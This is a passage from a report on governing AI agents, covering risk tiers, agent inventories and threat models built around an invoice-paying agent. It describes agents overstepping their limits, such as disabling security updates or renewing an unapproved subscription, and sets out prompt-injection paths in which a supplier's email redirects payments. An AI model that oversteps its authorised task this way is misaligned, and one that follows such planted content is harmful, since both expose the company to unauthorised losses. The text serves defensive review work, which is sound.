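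Teams that build agents on a shared pattern give up some design freedom, and a flaw in the pattern reaches every agent built on it. The controls they inherit tend to be firewalls, logins, logging and the like. This usually leaves what the agent is for and what it may do to be reviewed separately, and many of the new problems lie there. US federal practice is to authorize software for a particular mission and the people who carry it out, so using the same software for another mission requires another authorization. An agent approved for invoices would likewise need a further review before it handled payroll, even on an identical platform.

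When review effort is set by risk, reviewers spend more time on the agents whose failure would do the most harm. Suppose the company puts 20 of its 200 agents in the highest tier at 20 hours per change, 60 in the middle at six hours, and 120 in the lowest at half an hour. The monthly total is 400 + 360 + 60 = 820 hours, or between five and six reviewers, and the riskiest agents get more than three times the review time they had before. Pillitteri argued for this approach at the event MeriTalk covered. She said that an agency that tries to do everything on the list has become "a compliance shop" and isn't managing risk.

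The drawback is that 120 agents get almost no scrutiny, so wrongly putting an agent in that group matters a good deal. A team with a launch date has a motive to call its agent low-risk even when it isn't. Carroll describes programmes with a similar motive, which search for whichever approving official seems to demand the least documentation.

The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the US military to set mandatory timelines for authorizations, offer appeals when they stall, explain delays in writing and report to Congress twice a year. Carroll sees this as a correction, because approving officials are held responsible for breaches but previously faced no consequences for delay. The new rules could also overcorrect, because an official who has run out of time and must justify any further delay has a reason to approve a system that still needs work.

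### What delay costs, and the case for slowing down

When approval takes too long, people have a reason to bypass it. In Carroll's invented project, the manager must either release updates without approval and ask forgiveness later, or hold back fixes for months while users wait. A clerk tired of waiting for the invoice agent could connect a personal one to the company mailbox in an afternoon. The company would then bear that agent's risks without limiting what it can do or logging its actions, and might not know it existed.

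Other projects never get past the pilot. MeriTalk reported that Nick Polk, the director of cybersecurity at the White House budget office, said of federal authorizations that "nobody ever says no, but nobody ever says 'yes'". Without a decision, the team can't expand the project or learn what to fix. If the invoice agent's pilot covered 20 of the 400 daily invoices, clerks would still process 22,800 invoices by hand during a 12-week review. Some services never enter a review. Carroll, citing the audit office of the US Congress, reports that agencies wanted new cloud services but would not sponsor their authorization because of the cost, which included hiring more staff.

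Delay can also make systems less safe. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that software had contributed to civilian deaths while critical fixes waited for authorization. This is one person's account, but an approval process that holds back new features also holds back repairs. An Amazon Web Services employee similarly complained that long approvals keep the company's more secure designs from its government customers, though Amazon would gain from faster approval.

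The first argument for slowing deployment is that reviewers have little to rely on yet. NIST has not published a draft of its agent controls, and agents perform worst on work whose results nobody can check quickly. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when an agent goes wrong. In their view, the barrier to operating agents safely is increasingly that an organisation's governance may not keep pace with the agents' complexity and scale.

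Reviewers also have the most influence before they approve a system. The official in Carroll's example refuses to approve a system that has only its most critical controls, fearing that the programme will add no others after approval. Carroll wants officials to be more flexible, but rejects an earlier proposal from the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory group, to skip compliance work before authorization. Financial penalties can't undo a leak of sensitive data from a system that nobody assessed.

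Changing agents less often also reduces the workload more than most of the remedies do. If the company allowed each agent one material change a quarter instead of one a month, the 1,200 hours would fall to 400, which is less than three reviewers' work. A 12-week review would end at most one version behind instead of three, and a review that began right after a change would finish before the next change. Urgent security fixes would need a separate, faster route.

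Whether to speed up the review or slow down the deployment depends on how the review time is spent. Carroll's first-time applicants spend months finding the right official, getting into portals and reformatting documents, and eliminating that work would not reduce security. Spending less time examining what an agent can do could reduce security, so a company without enough reviewers for that work should run fewer agents or change them less often. Agents can still do limited work during the review. For example, the invoice agent could prepare payments for a clerk to send while reviewers examine its power to make payments itself.

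## Listing the agents and sorting them by risk

A company can only review the agents it knows about, so it starts with an inventory of every agent and what each one can do. It then sorts the agents into risk tiers, and agents in the same tier receive the same depth of review. Sorting is harder than listing because the published methods can put the same agent in different tiers.

### Finding every agent

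A company's own developers build some of its agents, employees connect others to their work accounts, and suppliers add more to software the company already uses. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), uses the term "agent sprawl" for agents multiplying without central management. IMDA recommends that one central system issue and track every agent's identity and permissions, so that the company can spot anomalies and remove identities it no longer needs.

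Asking each team for a list will identify the agents that people are willing to declare. The others leave traces, because an agent needs a model to run on and usually a credential to do anything useful. Security staff can search the records of keys and tokens, the outside apps that employees have given access to their mailboxes, network traffic to AI providers, and expense claims for AI subscriptions.

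The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the first edition of the five-country guidance whose Canadian edition came up earlier. It recommends regularly comparing the registry with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't registered. Denying access also helps complete the registry, because the owner of an unregistered agent has to come forward when it stops working. But it won't catch an agent that uses an employee's own login, because other systems identify it as the employee. Staff might notice such an agent by its pace, for example if a clerk's account opens 400 emails in ten minutes.

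Sub-agents are also difficult to list because one may exist for only a few minutes, so a list of running agents is soon out of date. It is more practical to note on the parent agent's record which sub-agents it may start and which permissions it may pass on.

Agents inside purchased software are easy to miss because nobody at the company decided to deploy them. The pharmaceutical company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, confines such agents by default to the product they came with, which reduces the damage an unlisted agent can do elsewhere.

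OpenAI advises listing pilots as well as agents in full use. Each deployment needs its own record, even if two use the same product. A programming agent that can only suggest changes poses a different risk from the same agent with permission to alter a live system.

### What each record holds

OpenAI's minimum is the accountable owner, the business purpose, the systems and data within reach, and the possible actions. A reviewer needs somewhat more than that:

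| Part of the record | What it would cover for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Owner | The named person in accounts who answers for the agent and can order it stopped |
| Purpose | Paying invoices that match a purchase order, without making new commitments |
| Model | The supplier, the exact version, and whether the supplier can change it without notice |
| Harness | The software and its version, where it runs, and how many steps it allows per invoice |
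| Tools | Reading email, checking purchase orders, editing supplier records, paying up to $5,000 |
| Credentials | The accounts and keys the agent uses, what each one opens, and when each expires |
| Memory | Whether notes last from one invoice to the next, and who can correct them |
| Data | Suppliers' bank details and invoices, with emails from outside marked as untrusted |
| Approval points | None before a payment, and one check of all payments at the end of the day |
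| Logs | Which tool calls, payments and record changes they cover, and whether the agent could alter them |

Each tool's entry should include what the tool does as well as its name. "Supplier records" could mean permission to look up a postcode or to change a bank account. Two entries in this table should already worry a reviewer, because the agent reads untrusted emails and nobody approves its payments.

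### Bills of materials for agents

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program, so that customers can quickly check whether they have a component when somebody finds a flaw in it. Newer versions for AI list models, training data and training environments. A reviewer could learn from these documents that the invoice agent contains a payment library, but not that it can pay $5,000 without anyone's approval.

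*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a bill of materials that covers an agent's authority. The bill refers to the existing documents for software and models, and adds fields for autonomy, tools, credentials, memory, approvals, logs and communication with other agents. The fields follow a fixed format, so software can check a record and compare two versions of it. A company can store a hash of the agent's instructions, which is a short code that changes whenever the text changes. The company can then show that the instructions were edited without disclosing their text.

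To test the AgentRiskBOM format, Dutta and Moharir filled in records for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT, OpenHands and Aider. They also wrote 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories, such as missing approvals and misused credentials, and identified the fields a reviewer would need to notice each category. AgentRiskBOM had the fields for 100% of the categories that applied to the 13 agents, compared with 10.5% for a software bill of materials and 20.9% for an AI bill of materials.

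These percentages are weak evidence of how well the format works in practice, because the same two people chose the risks, the fields and the rule for matching them. A better test would be to give the records to reviewers who had no part in the design and count the risks they find.

Dutta and Moharir also made 33 changes to the records, up to three per agent. The changes included adding tools, widening permissions, removing approvals and switching off logging. Their comparison program found all 33 and identified the type of each. But the program only had to compare two structured files, so the result doesn't show that it would notice a change to a running agent that nobody had recorded.

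Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the format depends on accurate declarations. If an update lets the invoice agent's payment tool issue refunds and nobody amends the record, the old and new versions will match. A company can reduce this dependence by filling in some fields automatically, for instance by copying permissions from the payment system every night. A person would still need to judge the agent's purpose and the sensitivity of its data.

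The study also scored each agent's risk out of 100, based on its autonomy, its most dangerous tool, the sensitivity of its data, its exposure to the outside, its memory and any weaknesses in its governance. The average was 53.5. AutoGPT scored highest, at 71, and was the only agent whose overall score was labelled "High". However, seven of the 13 agents combined high autonomy with powerful tools, which the study treats as a priority for review.

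A second formula with different weights ranked the agents in a broadly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean an identical order). But the two formulas gave only six of the 13 agents (46%) the same label, out of five possible labels. The scores may therefore help a company decide which agents to review first, but they are a poor basis for deciding which agents get a light review.

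### Scoring an agent with ARC

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) gives a more explicit method for assigning tiers. The reviewer scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve factors. The last column below shows the invoice agent's scores, assuming it works unattended, somebody checks its payments once a day, and it keeps no notes between invoices.

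| Factor | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | A person can step in | Nobody oversees it in real time | 3 |
| Decision scope | One task | A business function | The whole organisation | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Separate actions | Chained steps | Continuous feedback loops | 2 |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or changes content | Carries out transactions | 3 |
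| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Third-party or cross-domain systems | 2 |
| Blast radius | One user | A team or department | The whole organisation or the public | 2 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory | 2 |
| Reversibility | Full | Partial | None, or effects that cascade | 3 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Directs fleets of agents | 1 |
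| Data sensitivity | Public | Internal or confidential | Regulated or most valuable | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | None | Limited | Combines sessions or draws inferences | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | External routes or several tools | 2 |

The total is 24, an average of 2. Another reviewer could reasonably disagree with several of these scores. For example, system reach could be 3 because payments go to outside banks. The blast radius scale is awkward because it is defined by users and departments, not money, so a loss of $2 million within the accounts department would still score 2.

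An agent belongs in the high tier if it scores 3 on any factor or has the highest of five autonomy levels, at which the user can only watch. Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that low scores on some factors couldn't offset a serious risk on another. The invoice agent scores 3 on three factors, so it belongs in the high tier. For this tier they suggest controls such as outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and say board approval may be necessary. The medium tier gets controls such as a kill switch, and the low tier gets documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs.

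The average score has no effect on whether an agent is in the low or medium tier under Liu and colleagues' rule, although they say it helps to separate the two. An agent is in the low tier only if all its scores are 1. If any score is 2, the agent is at least in the medium tier, whatever its average. Twelve factors with three possible scores each give 3¹² = 531,441 combinations, and only one of them is in the low tier.

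None of the paper's seven sample agents falls in the low tier. Even a tool that only suggests code to a programmer is in the medium tier. This affects how many reviewers a company needs. The earlier example had 200 agents, 120 of them in a low tier, and needed 820 hours of review a month. Moving those 120 to the middle tier, at six hours each, would raise the total to 1,480 hours. Giving all 200 agents six hours each would take only 1,200. ARC would therefore save this company work only if its low tier were less strict.

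The paper also shows how easily people can misapply the scale. Its sample transaction agent makes purchases and payments but scores 1 for action authority, the score for agents that only read or advise. Under the paper's scale, the agent should score 3, which would move it from the medium tier to the high tier. ARC also has a checkbox for agents that process financial transactions, but ticking it changes only the recommended controls. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective, so a second person should score any agent a team wants to keep out of the high tier.

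### OpenAI's three measures

OpenAI suggests three quantities for comparing deployments, none of which requires a score. An agent's reachable surface is all the data, systems, actions and destinations available to it. Its effective blast radius is the harm still possible with the enforced controls in place. Its maximum completed effect is the worst outcome it can cause before another independent decision is required.

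The invoice agent can reach the mailbox, the purchase orders, the supplier records and the payment system. It can also send money to any bank account that the payment system can pay, because it can change the account number in a supplier's record. The $5,000 limit on each payment reduces the possible damage if the payment system enforces it. If payments are checked only once a day, the agent could still make 400 payments of $5,000, a total of $2 million, before the next check.

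This calculation assumes that the agent makes no more than 400 payments a day, the usual number of invoices. A malfunctioning agent could make more unless the payment system enforces that number as a maximum. How often somebody checks the payments matters as much as the payment limit. With a check only once every five working days, the figure would be $10 million.

The maximum completed effect doesn't measure how likely the loss is, and it leaves out harm that is hard to express in dollars. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customers' cases and drafts replies. A person who approves each reply can stop a harmful message, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and might disclose them by another route. The invoice agent's reviewer should likewise record possible leaks of bank details alongside the $2 million.

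OpenAI doesn't say which values belong in which tier, so each company has to set its own thresholds. A sum of $2 million could be ruinous for one business and minor for another.

### The schemes from Singapore and AWS

IMDA separates the factors that affect how harmful a failure would be from those that affect how likely it is. The factors affecting harm include how much error the work can tolerate, the agent's access to sensitive data, the range of actions it can take and how easily people can reverse them. Those affecting likelihood include the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the system, and reliance on an outside provider. Access to external systems affects both, since an agent can leak data to them and receive malicious instructions from them.

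The framework has no scores or formula, so a company can adapt it easily, but two reviewers may reach different answers. The invoice agent would rank high for impact, because IMDA names financial transactions as work where little error is acceptable. The agent's likelihood of failure is less clear, because matching invoices to purchase orders is fairly simple but supplier emails expose the agent to attack.

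In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, a company that sells automation software, sorted tasks instead of whole agents. Dayos uses an agent to handle its own IT requests. The company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether people could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, by itself, with an audit every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

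This method would suit the invoice agent well because checking a purchase order and changing a supplier's bank details carry very different risks, which a single tier for the whole agent hides. But the method depends on sorting each request correctly. If the agent does the sorting, a crafted email might persuade it that changing bank details is routine. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners therefore want system designers or operators to decide when an action needs human approval.

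AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, distinguishes what an agent may do (agency) from how freely it acts without a person (autonomy). It sets out four scopes:

1. The agent only reads and advises. It might find a time when two colleagues could meet.
2. The agent can make changes, but a person approves each one that matters. It would ask before sending the invitation.
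3. A person starts the task, and the agent completes it without further approval. It would book the meeting itself.
4. The agent also starts tasks itself. It might notice from a summary of one meeting that six people had agreed to another, and book it.

The invoice agent could belong in scope 3 or scope 4. It starts work when an email arrives, which suggests scope 4. But AWS also allows scope 3 tasks to begin in a workflow that people manage, and accounts payable could count as one. A separate AWS post for public-sector customers gives automatic responses to defined security events as an example of scope 3, which supports putting the invoice agent there.

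A larger problem is that agency and autonomy rise together through the four scopes, although AWS explains that an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. The invoice agent has a few narrow powers and uses them without supervision. Scope 4 is meant for agents with comprehensive access to systems, so a reviewer who chose it would prepare for powers the invoice agent doesn't have.

### Three properties that are dangerous together

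A rule of thumb can flag some dangerous agents before anyone scores them. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, because a prompt injection could then make the agent send the data out. Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists cases in products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Slack and others. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data could leave by.

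A single tool can have all three properties. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The connector could read public comments, which anyone could write, open private code and publish changes. A reviewer who checked only for dangerous combinations of tools would have missed this connector.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from stealing data to taking action. Its three properties are processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change something or communicate externally. An agent should have no more than two of them in one session. If it needs all three, it should not operate autonomously and needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. The invoice agent has all three, so the rule forbids running it with only a daily check.

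An agent with only two of the properties isn't necessarily safe. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objects that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. For example, if the invoice agent could no longer see confidential records but could still make payments, a planted instruction might lead it to pay a fraudulent invoice. Both rules also concern attackers, so neither covers an agent that renews a subscription by mistake. They are better reasons to move an agent up a tier than down.

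### Where the methods disagree

The invoice agent in its present form needs a thorough review under both ARC and the maximum completed effect, but the two methods give different results when the design changes. The table compares three cases, with Meta's rule as a further check. The third case is a different agent, which answers employees' questions from payroll records that contain legally protected personal data.

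| Version | ARC | Maximum completed effect | Meta's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent pays by itself, with a daily check | High tier | $2 million | Not allowed without supervision |
| A clerk approves every payment and record change | High tier | No payment without a decision | Allowed |
| Payroll agent reads trusted records and changes nothing | High tier | No payment, but possible disclosure | Allowed |

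The second version stays in ARC's high tier because the agent still carries out transactions that may be irreversible. Those two scores reflect the agent's power to pay, regardless of whether a clerk approves each payment or the limit is $5 or $5,000. The maximum completed effect is better for comparing designs because it takes approvals and limits into account, but it also counts controls that may not work. If the clerk approves everything without reading it, the agent can still cause a $2 million loss.

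A team could therefore get its agent a light review by describing a control that nobody has tested. To prevent this, the company can calculate the maximum completed effect twice, first without the untested controls and then with them. The first figure should determine the depth of the review. Once tests have confirmed the controls, the second figure shows how much risk is left for the responsible official to accept. If nobody has tested the invoice agent's $5,000 limit, the first figure is the most money the payment system can send in a day.

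Commercial interests are another reason to use more than one method. OpenAI sells agents, AWS sells the computing services they run on, and Meta develops its own. AWS lists controls for all four scopes and rules none of them out, and it sells many of those controls. Dayos was describing its own product when it reported saving $121,000 a year in licence fees. These interests don't make the methods wrong. Reviewers can easily calculate the maximum completed effect for any vendor's agent, and Meta's rule restricts agents that Meta itself might want to deploy.

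### The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks

The guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners is more restrictive than any of these schemes. Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it, and none of them sells agents. They describe five classes of risk:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker takes over its identity.
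- **Design and configuration:** the set-up is insecure, for instance because the system checks permissions only when the agent starts.
- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. An agent told to keep a server running might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- **Structure:** errors or attacks spread through connected agents and tools.
- **Accountability:** nobody can work out which agent, person or design choice caused an action.

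These classes describe causes, so one agent can face all five. In the agencies' example of privilege risk, a company gives a purchasing agent, much like the invoice agent, broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments with the agent's authority. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

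The agencies conclude that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition, last modified in September 2026, keeps this advice. A company that follows the advice literally would not let an agent pay suppliers or read their bank details. Tiering, by contrast, lets a company use an agent for riskier work after a stricter review.

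The main argument for the agencies' position is that stricter reviews may not yet be good enough, and a high tier gives little protection if its extra checks don't work. There is no agreed way to test agents, and the two AgentRiskBOM formulas gave different labels in most cases. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), whose report on AI safety research has more than 100 contributors, find that some practices for managing agents are well established while others, especially for systems of several agents, are still being researched.

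But the agencies don't define "low-risk", and much of their guidance would be unnecessary if organisations followed the advice literally. For example, they recommend human approval for high-impact actions, short-lived credentials for privileged ones, and autonomy that increases in stages. They also tell organisations to plan cautiously until security practices, tests and standards mature. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, the Australian agency has since given similar advice on using agents to defend networks, which is not a low-risk task. This suggests that the agencies meant the restriction as a starting point.

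A literal reading would also forbid some uses that seem reasonable. Bank of Singapore, another of IMDA's case studies, uses agents to draft memos on where clients' wealth comes from. The data is very sensitive, but the agents can't start work on their own or make decisions, and staff check the results. The main remaining danger is a leak, which the bank can address by restricting what the agents can read and where they can send it.

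The advice is most useful when a company applies it to what an agent can complete alone. An agent can still help with work that is costly, sensitive or hard to reverse, as long as an independent decision or an enforced control can stop it before it causes harm. For example, the invoice agent may read and match invoices, but it should not be able to send $2 million before someone reviews the payment.

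## Tracing how a chain of actions could cause harm

The maximum completed effect measures how much damage an agent could do, but not how that damage would happen. A reviewer who knows that the invoice agent could pay out $2 million in a day still needs a threat model to work out what might lead it to pay the wrong people and what would stop it. An agent's threat model consists mainly of paths, each starting with something that influences the agent and ending with a consequential action, meaning one that is costly, regulated or hard to reverse.

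### The procedure

OpenAI advises reviewers to treat an agent as an actor inside the company as well as a piece of software, and to follow each path as far as the system it would affect. A reviewer can do this on paper in six steps:

1. Write down the authorised task, including its limits. The invoice agent pays invoices that match a purchase order and makes no new commitments.
2. List every input that an outsider can influence. For the invoice agent these are suppliers' emails and attachments, and any details in the supplier records that came from suppliers.
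3. List the consequential actions, here paying, changing bank details and disclosing confidential data.
4. Trace every path from an input to an action, including paths that run through stored data or other software.
5. For each path, name the enforced control that cuts it and the person responsible for that control. An enforced control is a limit applied by software outside the model, which holds whatever the model decides. If there isn't one, write "none".
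6. Note which changes to the agent would reopen the path.

Some of the inputs in step 2 may come from colleagues. Goel describes an agent that helps a company's developers and holds credentials for all of the company's code. An employee who can't open a particular project could ask the agent to fetch it, and so could anyone who had taken over that employee's account.

An instruction telling the agent to ignore suspicious emails doesn't count as a control in step 5. Neither does a second model that only flags odd requests. OpenAI classes such a model as an advisory check, which should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

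A control can break the chain of actions that leads to harm even if the agent falls for the attack. In OpenAI's example, a developer asks a programming agent to fix a bug, and the code contains instructions to install an unapproved component and disable a security test. The company's rules on components and code changes block both actions, and the agent can't add its proposed fix to the product. It may still waste time or propose something harmful, but nothing harmful reaches the live system.

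### Why harmless tools can be harmful together

For a large system, OpenAI suggests modelling the parts separately at first, starting with credentials, the execution environment, the points that enforce policy, and the tools. A reviewer who stopped there would miss harm that arises only when the agent combines tools. The invoice agent has four:

| Tool | What it takes in | What it changes or sends | What that affects later |
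|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | Text from anyone who knows the address | Nothing | Everything the agent does next |
| Check purchase order | Orders written by staff | Nothing | Whether the agent treats an invoice as due |
| Edit supplier record | Details chosen by the agent | Names, telephone numbers, bank details | Where payments go |
| Pay invoice | An amount from the agent, an account from the record | Up to $5,000 and a short reference text | An outside bank account |

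Together, the tools let the author of an email influence where the money goes, which Goel calls a composition risk. Each tool looks acceptable alone because reading an email changes nothing, staff can reverse an edit, and the payment tool sends a limited sum to the account on record.

Checking every sequence of calls is impractical, so the reviewer takes the tools in ordered pairs and asks whether anything the first returns or changes could alter what the second does. Four tools make 16 pairs, counting each tool's effect on its own later calls, compared with 64 sequences of three calls. Twenty tools make 400 pairs, compared with 8,000 sequences. For each "yes", the reviewer draws an arrow from the first tool to the second, then follows the arrows from the untrusted inputs to the consequential actions. This also reveals longer chains, because every chain is made of these arrows.

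Whatever the agent reads goes into its prompt, so a tool that reads untrusted text has an arrow to every other tool. Arrows through stored data are easier to miss. The invoice agent keeps no notes between invoices, but a changed supplier record has much the same effect as a memory, because it can redirect a payment weeks after the agent read the email.

The payment tool can also send information, because its reference text goes to the recipient. An agent that copied confidential details into that field would disclose them. OpenAI warns reviewers about any combination of sensitive data and a way to send it outside, and about a shell with unrestricted network access. It wants companies to treat tests of these combinations as seriously as their other security tests.

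An agent can sometimes cause harm through a system that has permissions it lacks. In another of Goel's scenarios, a programming agent runs in a restricted environment but can start the company's release pipeline, the automated system that builds software and puts it into use. The pipeline has credentials for the live system. A reviewer who looked only at the agent's environment would miss that the agent can change the live system through the pipeline.

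### A supplier's email that leads to a payment

The most serious path for the invoice agent starts with an email that appears to come from a supplier and gives new bank details. The agent updates the supplier's record. When the real supplier next sends an invoice, the agent matches it to a genuine purchase order and pays the wrong account.

The email could cause harm without containing a hidden instruction. Fraudsters have long sent clerks false notices of new bank details, and the same notices could mislead an agent. A filter that looks for planted instructions might miss these notices.

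Most of the existing controls don't block this path. The purchase order is real, so the matching rule allows the payment. The $5,000 limit caps each loss but not the number of losses. If the supplier sends three invoices a week for $4,000 each and complains after four weeks without payment, the company will have lost $48,000. The daily check won't help either if the clerk sees familiar names and amounts with no sign that an account has changed.

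A rule against paying accounts less than a week old only delays the payment unless somebody checks the change during that week. An employee could confirm the change by phoning the supplier, using a number from a source that the agent can't alter. The agent can edit phone numbers as well as bank details, so if the fraudster's email also included a false phone number, the call could go to the fraudster.

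### Failures without an attacker

Goel assumes that agents are "benign but fallible", meaning that they try to follow their instructions but may misunderstand them. Tracing paths from hostile inputs won't find every failure of this kind. A reviewer can also work backwards from each consequential action and ask what mistaken but plausible reason could lead the agent to take it. Points where the task could get stuck are also worth checking, because an agent may find its own way around an obstacle.

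An agent can misread its goal. If a manager tells the invoice agent to clear the backlog by Friday, it might pay invoices that the company is disputing. A "disputed" mark that blocks payment and that only staff can remove would prevent this. Reid and colleagues note that agents can lose track of a task over a long history and often misstate their confidence, so the reviewer shouldn't count on the agent to ask when it is unsure.

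An agent can also repeat an action that has already worked. The payment system might send $5,000 but fail to return a confirmation, so the agent tries again. Twenty such payments would total $100,000, each within the limit. The payment system can prevent this by refusing a second payment for the same invoice number. OpenAI also recommends enforced limits on how long an agent can run and how much work it can pass to other agents.

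When the agent renews the document-signing subscription, it extends its own task by paying for a service that it infers the task needs. A rule requiring a purchase order would usually stop the payment, but last year's order for the same subscription might still be open and let it through. OpenAI's remedy combines task-scoped authority, which is permission for one task that expires after a limited time, with a separate approval for any new commitment.

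The review could record the two paths like this:

| Entry | Redirected payment | Unauthorised renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A false email about bank details | A genuine renewal notice |
| Attacker | Yes | No |
| Steps | Read email, edit record, match a real invoice, pay | Read notice, infer that the task needs the service, match an old order, pay |
| Harm | Repeated losses until somebody notices | A contract that nobody authorised |
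| Controls that don't cut it | Purchase-order match, $5,000 limit, daily check | Approved supplier list, $5,000 limit |
| Control that cuts it | The database holds new bank details until an employee confirms them by telephone, using a number the agent can't edit | The payment system holds any renewal or new contract until an authorised employee approves it |
| Responsible person | Manager of the supplier database | Head of purchasing |
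| State of the control | None yet, so the agent may not edit bank details | None yet, so staff must close old subscription orders |
| Reopens if | The agent gains another way to change accounts or telephone numbers | The agent gains another way to pay or to accept terms |

The control's status is the most important entry for the person approving the agent. The temporary measure for the first path removes the agent's ability to make the change. The measure for the second path is weaker because it depends on staff finding every old order.

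### What the reference lists add

Reviewers tend to trace the paths they already have in mind, and published lists of threats can suggest others. OpenAI recommends STRIDE (Microsoft's list of six kinds of threat to software) and ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, from the research organisation MITRE). OWASP lists the top ten risks for agentic applications. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), NIST's November 2026 draft taxonomy, updates an earlier edition (Vassilev et al., 2025).

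| List | What it contains | What it could add to the invoice review | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service, elevation of privilege | Whether the company could prove who ordered a payment | Permitted actions taken for a bad reason, such as the renewal |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' aims and techniques, with case studies | Attacks on the model or its suppliers | Failures without an attacker |
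| OWASP's agentic top ten | Risks such as goal hijacking, tool misuse, poisoned memory and cascading failures | Whether clerks will approve a payment because the agent explains it convincingly | How several risks join into one path in a particular company |
| NIST's draft taxonomy | Attacks and remedies, sorted by stage of the system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge | Common terms for describing an attack to a vendor or tester | Failures without an attacker |

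In the Federal Register (2026), NIST described the 2025 edition as covering attacks on machine learning generally. The new draft concentrates on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them, according to NIST's announcement. That should make it more useful to someone reviewing an agent, although it is organised around attackers and the renewal did not involve an attacker.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* argues that lists sorted by attack type don't tell a designer which component is exposed or how long an attack might take. "Prompt injection" could mean an email that affects the next payment or a note that affects a payment next month, and these need different controls. *AI Agent Attack Surface Map and Security Checklist*, a developer's blog post (Ganglani, 2026), partly addresses this problem by matching OWASP's ten risks to eight places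 where an agent is exposed.

The survey sorts 116 papers into a grid of seven layers of an agent system and four timescales. Seven of the 28 cells contain no published defence, and three of those seven contain documented attacks. One person did all the sorting. The search largely excluded vendors' advisories and talks at hacker conferences, so companies may already use defences that the grid doesn't show.

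Although the survey also argues that a control at one layer can't detect an attack confined to another, a control can limit an attack without detecting it. If the supplier database holds every change of bank details until an employee confirms it, that rule blocks every path that relies on a changed account, whether it starts with a false email, a poisoned note or the model's own mistake. OpenAI likewise recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. Controls placed there make the review less dependent on a complete list of attacks, though the reviewer still needs a complete list of consequential actions.

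### Paths through several agents and organisations

When one agent's output becomes another's input, a harmful chain of actions can run through both. The company might split the invoice agent in two, so that one agent reads emails and updates records while the other only pays. Each would have fewer permissions, but the redirected payment would still go through if the paying agent trusted the records. The reviewer should trust an agent's messages no more than the least reliable material that agent has read.

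Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of multi-agent system by how much common governance the agents share:

- Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents. The company could change or stop either half of its divided invoice agent.
- Under federated governance, several organisations run agents under agreed rules, for instance in a marketplace where suppliers' agents submit invoices. The company can't stop a supplier's agent by itself, and the participants' interests may conflict.
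- In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority. A stranger's agent might send the company an invoice, and failures can spread through whole populations of agents.

With each tier, the company is less able to apply the controls itself, so a path record for such a system needs to include who can apply each one. If that is another organisation, the company should also look for a control it can apply itself.

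A failure between organisations can happen even when both agents work correctly. For example, a supplier's agent might reissue any unpaid invoice under a new number after three days, while the company's payments take four days to arrive. The company's invoice agent may then pay both invoices, and the block on repeated invoice numbers won't stop it. The company could prevent the second payment without the supplier's help by capping the total it pays against each purchase order.

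Reid and colleagues leave out failures in which a person breaks the agreed rules, so a supplier who uses an agent to cheat still belongs among the attackers in step 2. There is also little research on this area. Only nine of the 144 entries in the survey's grid cover slow attacks on groups of agents, their outside suppliers and their governance. According to the survey, these include the most severe threats, but nine entries are little evidence for ranking severity.

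### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, by a route that included one of the company's own AI tools. According to Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, an engineer's compromised laptop gave an attacker access to an internal service and a way to submit unauthorised withdrawals.

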